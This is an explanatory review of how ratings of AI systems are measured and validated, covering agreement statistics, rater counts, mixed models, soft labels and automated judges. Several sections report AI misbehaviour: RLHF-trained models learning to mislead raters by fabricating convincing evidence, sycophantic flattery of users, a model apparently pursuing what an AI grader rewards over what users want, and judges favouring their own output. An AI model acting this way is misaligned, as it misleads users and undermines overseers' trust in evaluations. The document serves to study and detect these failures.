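In August 2026, Caban reported how 55 papers published since 2022 on evaluating AI agents had measured agreement. The most secure finding is that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Another five gave only raw agreement, 11 used a coefficient that did not fit the design, and two used a suitable one without a threshold or a reason for choosing it. Only 11 met all of Caban's criteria, which puts the rate of misuse at 80%.

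Caban had coded the papers alone, so three language models from different developers independently coded the full texts. The four coders agreed well on which coefficient each paper reported (alpha 0.834). They agreed less on how well the coefficient suited the design, the judgement behind the 80% figure. Alpha for that judgement was 0.536, below the 0.67 that Caban proposes as a minimum even for exploratory work. The coders' individual estimates of misuse ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave to support their codes did not appear in the papers.

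Caban discloses all this and bases the argument on the 26 papers instead. But some of those 26 describe benchmarks graded by software, for instance by running tests on an agent's code, so they had no rater agreement to report. Five of the 55 papers did not rate anything. Caban also chose papers partly to illustrate known kinds of mistake, so neither 47% nor 80% is an estimate of the rate across the field.

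### One rater or the average of several

Agreement coefficients usually describe single ratings, but researchers often use an average of several, which is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out, though a bias that all the raters share does not. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

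If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average of five raters' scores will have a reliability of (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77. Adding a sixth rater raises this to 0.80, but reaching 0.90 takes 14 raters.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) checked the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings on a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of 13 had 0.95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Agreement between the two sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages, close to what the formula predicts. They advise reporting both figures, since the single-rating figure describes the rating process and the average figure describes the data that people will use. They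 knew of no similar formula for majority votes, but researchers can estimate the reliability of those votes by repeating the study or resampling the ratings they have.

Some qualities need far more raters than others for reliable scores. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers scored 200 written conversations about films on 18 qualities, with about five ratings per conversation. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, while the reliability of the average of five ratings ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. By the Spearman-Brown formula, humanness would need 30 raters to reach 0.80.

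A simpler model in the same study gave single ratings a reliability of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in raters' severity, but both models count those differences as error and should give similar results. The zeros probably come from a failure in fitting the simpler model, especially since Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.14 and 0.28.

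Low reliability also limits how well anyone can check an automated judge. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with the human scores is only about the square root of those scores' reliability. For accuracy in the film study, that is 0.55 against single ratings and 0.83 against averages of five. A judge that correlates at 0.5 with one rater may therefore be excellent or mediocre. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), kappa was 0.17 between human raters and 0.60 between two leading models from different companies. The models may have shared the same mistakes. The paper's remedy is to redesign the labels and require a minimum level of human agreement before scoring any judge.

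### More raters or more items

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variation in scores among its sources. In a simple study, these are differences between items, differences in raters' severity, and interactions between rater and item, such as one rater's dislike of one answer. If each rater scores each item only once, the calculation can't separate the interaction from random noise.

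Suppose items account for 0.4 of the variance, severity for 0.2, and interaction and noise for 0.4. One rating then has a reliability of 0.4. With five raters who score every item, the reliability for an absolute standard is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2/5 + 0.4/5) = 0.77.

For ranking the items, severity is left out of the calculation because it affects them all equally, and reliability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4/5) = 0.83.

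When the aim is to rank AI systems, the most important interaction is between raters and systems. It is large when one rater likes the first model's style and another likes the second's. If every rater scores every system on every item, the reliability of the systems' averages is

G = S / (S + SR/r + SI/i + N/(ri)),

where S is the variance between systems, SR the interaction of systems with raters, SI the interaction of systems with items, N the remaining noise, r the number of raters and i the number of items. Adding items shrinks only the last two terms of the error, so if raters disagree about the systems, more items can't fix it.

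The table applies the formula to two invented cases, with 600 ratings per system in each design. S is 1 and N is 20 throughout.

| Case | 3 raters, 200 items | 20 raters, 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree about the systems (SR = 1, SI = 5) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Systems do well on different items (SR = 0.1, SI = 20) | 0.86 | 0.59 |

A pilot with several raters and varied items can show researchers which case applies, so they don't have to guess how to spend their budget.

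Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, ran this analysis on their own leaderboard. Three Bangla speakers gave 6,960 ratings of how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Differences in rater severity accounted for 22.1% of the total variation, compared with 0.7% for differences between the models. One rater strongly favored longer strings of emojis, while the others did so much less or not at all. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish anywhere from first to last.

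They put G at 0.34 and calculated that 27 raters would raise it to 0.80. By the same formula, keeping three raters and adding an unlimited number of sentences would raise it only to about 0.35. The estimate of 27 is too optimistic. It matches a calculation that treats all the spread in the models' observed averages as real differences between them, although much of that spread comes from the raters. The standard method subtracts the raters' share, which here leaves a negative estimate of the variance between models. Researchers conventionally set such estimates to zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which makes G zero too. The study offers no evidence that the models differ, so nobody can say how many raters it would take to detect a difference.

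The number of raters per item also matters when researchers test how well models predict human labels. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated one model that answered as people do and another whose answers were partly random noise, then looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two apart. In these simulations, which were based on five real datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, usually with more than ten raters per item.

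The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. For comments that people had rated for offensiveness, comparing the full spread of labels worked with 1,000 ratings, at 140 per item. Comparing only majority labels took 2,500 ratings, at two per item. Extra raters don't help with majority labels because the noisy model's most common answer also tends to be right given enough tries. But 1,000 ratings at 140 per item cover only about seven items. That is enough to detect a simulated flaw that affects every item, but a real model may fail on a few unusual questions that such a small sample would miss. The team has not tested its designs on newly collected data.

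### Ratings from the same person

Ordinary significance tests assume that every rating is a fresh piece of evidence, but 100 votes from one person repeat that person's tastes. If each rater gives m ratings that correlate at ρ with one another, the ratings carry as much information as

total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ten people each compare 100 pairs of answers, and their votes correlate at only 0.05. Their 1,000 votes are worth about 168. If model A wins 54% of them, the usual 95% interval runs from 51% to 57%, which looks like a clear win. The corrected interval runs from 46% to 62%.

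In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to measure how statistical significance changes when the analysis accounts for the same person rating several items. A simulated comparison based on 5,000 safety ratings from the DICES conversations had a p-value of 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together, and 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item, as if every rating came from a different person. For a set of social media comments, keeping batches and their raters together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

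A mixed model corrects for this by estimating the sources of variation together:

score = system + item + rater + (rater × system) + noise.

A mixed model treats the items and raters as samples from larger groups, so its conclusions can extend to people who did not take part. But the analyst has to include the right terms. In the emoji study, 19 of 28 differences between the evaluated models still appeared significant after the analysis allowed for raters' severity. None was significant when raters were the unit of analysis, which counted their disagreement about the models as error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows the same danger with its own first mixed model, which had the wrong structure.

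Mixed models can also overturn claims about groups of raters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. An earlier analysis had found effects of the raters' backgrounds but had not allowed for differences between individuals. When the new analysis did so, no trait had a clear effect by itself, although older raters still reacted more strongly to comments with hateful words. The ratings came from only 262 people, so they provide much less evidence about groups than their number suggests. The new analysis also used a method that pushes small effects towards zero, so weak effects may still exist.

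Power analysis estimates beforehand how likely a study is to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by d, researchers need about 2/d² independent votes. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 800 votes, and detecting 51%, roughly the top model's win rate against the second on Arena, takes about 20,000. If each rater casts 100 votes that correlate at 0.05, detecting 55% takes nearly 4,800 votes instead of 800.

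A study can have enough power for one question and too little for another. The film study could detect a single-rating reliability as low as 0.06, but an average of five such ratings would have a reliability of only 0.24, too low to be useful. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) describes a study plan with enough items to measure agreement but only about a 45% chance of detecting small to medium differences between teaching skills, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the skills do not differ.

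### Disagreement as error or as difference

All these coefficients treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable data, which makes sense if every item has one right answer that raters report imperfectly. For example, seven of ten raters may wrongly call the long answer about ibuprofen safe because they have never heard of its interaction with lisinopril. But raters can also disagree about whether a joke is harmless or insulting even when all of them understand it perfectly. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that researchers usually treat such disagreement as a noisy measurement of one truth, when it often reflects real differences in perception.

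Both kinds of disagreement can occur in the same dataset. Showing raters the drug's leaflet should reduce their disagreement about ibuprofen without changing their opinions of the joke. Researchers can test this on a few contested items before deciding how to combine the ratings.

| What researchers report | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label | The size of the majority and all minority views |
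| Label from a rater model | Extra weight for raters who seem accurate | Minority views that the model takes for mistakes |
| Distribution of labels | How opinion divides | Who holds each view, and whether anyone is wrong |
| Individual ratings | Who gave which label | Simplicity, and some of the raters' privacy |

A majority vote gives the same label to a 3-to-2 split and a 5-to-0 split. A rater model estimates each person's accuracy and weights their votes accordingly. For a yes-or-no question with independent raters, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the pharmacist outvotes five lay raters combined. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that these weights depend on the assumptions about raters' errors.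 A model that estimates accuracy from agreement with the crowd may instead favor the lay raters.

Researchers can also keep the raters' split as a soft label, such as "60% unsafe". With only five raters, this label is imprecise, because a 3 to 2 split is compatible with anywhere from 15% to 95% of the wider population calling the answer unsafe.

Models trained on soft labels can match human opinion more closely than models trained on majority votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), their predictions diverged from the raters' distributions by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.57 for models trained on majority votes (0 would be a perfect match). But in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels improved the match on contested comments and worsened it on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the raters had.

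A model can instead learn to predict each rater separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared all three approaches on social media posts that raters had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. On disputed posts, soft labels did not significantly improve on majority votes, and separate predictions were the least accurate. However, they made the model less confident when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones (0.50 against 0.71). With every approach, about 70% of predictions on disputed posts followed the majority, close to the 67% expected from picking one rater at random from a 2-to-1 split. The researchers also averaged the separate predictions into one answer, which left little chance of preserving minority views.

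Reward models can also learn from split votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts each set of votes into a soft label, the share of votes for A, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Three votes for A and one tie become 87.5% for A. But for one of its datasets, "clearly better" and "slightly better" both count as one full vote, so the soft label does not show how strongly people preferred A.

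## Testing whether ratings predict what matters

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If none of them has heard of a drug interaction, they will all rate as safe an answer that fails to mention it, and hiring more lay raters would repeat the mistake.

Raters can also share a tendency to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found this tendency in one of Anthropic's preference datasets. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can become severe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that it became unreliable.

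Three tests can reveal errors that raters share. Researchers can compare ratings with known answers, see whether ratings predict what happens when people use the outputs, and check whether ratings of different qualities stay distinct.

### Approval and correct answers

Known answers can come from software tests, planted errors or experts with plenty of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used software tests and untimed readers' answers to study what happens when developers train a model on human approval. They trained two small models, now far outdated. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

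For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and the other on Arena votes. There was no large set of human verdicts for the programs, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how people in a pilot had checked the code.

Then 35 experienced readers judged the story answers. They could see the story and had up to three minutes. Ten students had up to ten minutes to judge the programs, which they could run. Everyone earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

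| Source of the reward | Rise in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts on story answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Arena votes, applied to story answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy tests per program | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The raters took at least as much care after the models were trained, using the full three minutes for story answers from both versions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained story model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the raters wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

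Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut each story to 482 tokens, and an estimate made with GPT-4o suggests that this left too little text to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The researchers reran the version with the Arena-based reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

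Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for the original result, but the newer model or the new prompts probably made a difference too. When they put the missing-text flaws back and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team defends the setup as realistic. The team argues that many developers also cut long texts, and that people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the raters in this experiment at least had the story, while the reward models had nothing to check the answers against.

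The raters did accept more wrong answers from these models, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on true correctness, which became more accurate and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. Together with the rerun, this suggests that training favors persuasive answers over correct ones mainly when the source of the reward can't check whether they are correct, as when a rater judges medical answers without the drug's leaflet.

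### How easily a reader can check an answer

Raters' ability to catch errors also depends on what the model gives them to work with. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a model's written justifications help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. Raters judge some answers without a justification, which sorts the answers into four groups: correct answers that they accept or reject, and wrong answers that they accept or reject. Raters then judge the answers with the justification. The measure, v_bal, is the average of their accuracy in the four groups:

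v_bal = (C₁ + C₂ + W₁ + W₂) / 4,

where C₁ and C₂ are their accuracy on the correct answers first accepted and first rejected, and W₁ and W₂ are their accuracy on the wrong answers first rejected and first accepted. A rater who accepts everything is right about all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as for guessing, however many of the model's answers are correct.

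Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The drop could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped people who could already do much of the mathematics. For larger comparisons, Zhu's team used three language models as raters, which agreed moderately with the students (kappa about 0.5).

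By this measure, training that made models more accurate did not make their answers easier to check. One small model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose by up to 56 points during training. But during the stage that used preference comparisons, raters' accuracy on the hardest-to-spot wrong answers (W₂) fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing made the errors look convincing.

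Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores. Part of the reason may simply be that strong models make most of their errors on hard problems, where errors are difficult to catch no matter which model wrote the solution. Sorting the answers into four groups only partly corrects for this. Comparing every model's wrong answers to the same questions would be a fairer test.

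Two ways of rewriting the justifications helped, and both added new information. For mathematics, a model compared several solutions to the same problem and rewrote the justification to bring out inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewrite used an outside fact-check. Changing only the style of the justifications did not help, and neither did adding accurate statements of confidence. These results fit the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people rejected more wrong answers when they saw passages from the source than when they saw only the model's explanation.

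### Predicting results in use

There is no reference answer for whether a piece of advice will help a patient. Reiter, in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, ranks evaluations by how well they predict people's judgments of a text's quality in real use. The most direct evidence comes from measuring the effects of use. In a randomised trial, Reiter's group tested a system meant to help people stop smoking and found that it did not work. In a cheaper design, doctors read summaries of patient data written by people or by a computer, then chose a treatment, and the researchers checked whether the choice was right.

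To test ratings this way, researchers could have raters score a set of answers, assign the answers to users at random and see whether the scores predict the results. For the question about back pain, the result might be whether people who take lisinopril avoid ibuprofen. The set should include answers with middling scores, as long as they are safe. If users see only the top-rated answers, even valid scores will be too similar to predict anything.

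Other evaluations come closer to real use by judging finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the main score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The evaluators still stand in for the client, but they judge work that a client might pay for.

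The research group Epoch AI applied a similar idea to its own work. Its earlier post *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and checking how well AI does them as it improves. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in November 2026, Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. No model met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

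A test on an organisation's own tasks could separate two models that tie on an index of benchmarks. Benchmark performance and performance on that organisation's work are different constructs, so the tie would be a poor guide to which model the organisation should use, even though the index wouldn't be wrong. Another employer might see a smaller gap or the opposite order, since one organisation's tasks are a narrow sample of work.

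A model's work may also get higher ratings from a grader than from the people it works for. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but researchers could test it by having people and an AI grader score the same work.

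### Keeping two qualities apart

If a study asks about two qualities and the scores always rise and fall together, raters may be reporting one overall opinion twice. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting such problems by measuring each quality with two methods. Scores for the same quality from different methods should agree more closely than scores for different qualities from the same method.

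Keough (2026) provides data for such a comparison in *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. Some prompts asked for help with something unethical, and others asked for praise or for agreement with a false claim. A separate instance of one of the eight models rated every response from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness.

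A response can refuse a request and still be sycophantic. One user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office for tax purposes and asked the model to support the protest. The judge counted the response as a refusal, but the model had praised "the spirit of your protest", and the human score for sycophancy was 5 out of 5.

Five people rated 73 of the responses. The table gives rank correlations on those responses, with refusal scores reversed so that a high score means the model complied.

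| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy and refusal, both from the people | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy and refusal, both from the AI judge | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy, people against the judge | 0.23 |
| Refusal, people against the judge | 0.25 |

The people's scores fail Campbell and Fiske's test by a wide margin, because their scores for the two qualities correlated far more strongly with each other than with the judge's scores for the same qualities. The judge's scores pass, but a correlation of 0.23 is poor evidence that they measured what people mean by sycophancy.

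The raters were Keough, three members of Keough's family and one other person, and they knew the study's hypotheses. This is a serious weakness, but it probably doesn't explain the 0.71, since the study's main claim was that refusal and sycophancy differ. A halo effect is more plausible, in which each rater formed an overall impression of a response and used it for both scores. That would explain why each rater's scores for the two qualities were correlated even though the raters agreed poorly with one another on how sycophantic a response was (average kappa 0.21).

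The rubric can also confuse raters, because "refusal" has no clear meaning when the user asks for nothing harmful. Keough had four AI judges score a sample of 1,200 responses and explain their scores. In at least 26% of votes, the judge noted that the prompt requested nothing harmful. The share was 52% for prompts that sought approval of a lifestyle or behavior. In one prompt, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. A model that declined would be both refusing and avoiding flattery, so a rater could reasonably give matching scores.

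The judge's correlation of 0.07 exaggerates how well it separates the two qualities. Keough chose the 73 responses because the judge's repeated votes on them disagreed, so its scores there were unusually noisy. Across all the responses, the judge's correlation was 0.36, and the other three judges' ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 on the larger sample. The people's correlation of 0.71 is still much higher. But the four judges may separate the qualities because they all read the rubric literally, and their agreement doesn't show that this reading is right.

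The rubric seems to be the main problem, and a halo effect seems to make it worse. With 73 responses, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five raters came from one social circle, so we can't infer from them how other raters would behave. A better test would use only harmful requests and include both refusals and compliant responses, each with and without flattery. If independent raters still gave flattering and plain refusals the same sycophancy score, the raters or their training would be at fault.

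### Checking automated judges against people

When researchers check an automated judge against human labels, errors in the labels limit what agreement can prove. With two possible labels,

judge's accuracy = agreement + (1 − people's accuracy) − 2s,

where s is the share of items on which the people and the judge are both wrong. Suppose people are right on 90% of items and the judge agrees with them on 90%. Its accuracy is then 1 − 2s. Since s can be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, the judge may be right 100% of the time or only 80%. A perfect judge and one that makes twice as many mistakes as people would get the same agreement.

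High agreement can therefore show that a judge predicts these people's labels on this kind of item, but not that the labels are right. Experts can narrow the range by reviewing some items. They should check a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss every error that the people and the judge share. If 5% of the agreements turn out to be wrong, s is 0.045 and the judge's accuracy is 91%.

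Researchers also need to validate the specific type of score they will use. Keough's judge and the panel gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 96% of responses (kappa 0.78), but their 1-to-5 sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23. Even the 96% is weak evidence that the judge can detect sycophancy, because a judge that never flagged anything would have matched the panel on 88% of responses. The panel called only nine responses sycophantic, and Keough's judge missed three of them.

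*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of using a language model to grade open-ended work. The work included school essays, biology answers, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, which put the whole rubric into one prompt, did best overall. The others added steps, such as having a model rewrite the rubric, splitting it into weighted sub-criteria, or tuning the prompt on synthetic examples.

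The extra steps sometimes made grading much less accurate. On the responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the original rubric and 44% with a rewritten one. On essays, the two rubrics did about equally well. Checking one item at a time seemed to help some smaller models grade the biology answers, whose rubrics had up to 22 items, though most of these gains could be due to chance.

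Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with nonexperts. On essays, its average error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. The team estimates that the model cost less than a thousandth as much. Three people per task are too few to represent nonexperts in general. The comparison may also understate what current models can do, because newer models outperform GPT-4.1.

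All these errors are distances from expert grades, which the study treats as the truth, so a nonexpert who correctly spotted a flaw the experts had missed would count as less accurate. The lowest average errors on the four tasks ranged from 4% to 12% of the scale. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong labels and ambiguous questions may prevent these tasks from measuring further improvement. If so, a grader better than the experts could score worse than one that copied their mistakes.

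Dev and colleagues also list self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favor its own output, as a known bias, which is another reason to keep some human grading. Reiter, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that AI judges could replace most ratings by crowd workers and some error marking by experts, but could not replace evaluations that measure effects on users. With better models, AI judges can probably now do more of the experts' error marking. An AI judge can check whether an answer warns against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, but finding out whether patients follow the warning requires a study of patients.
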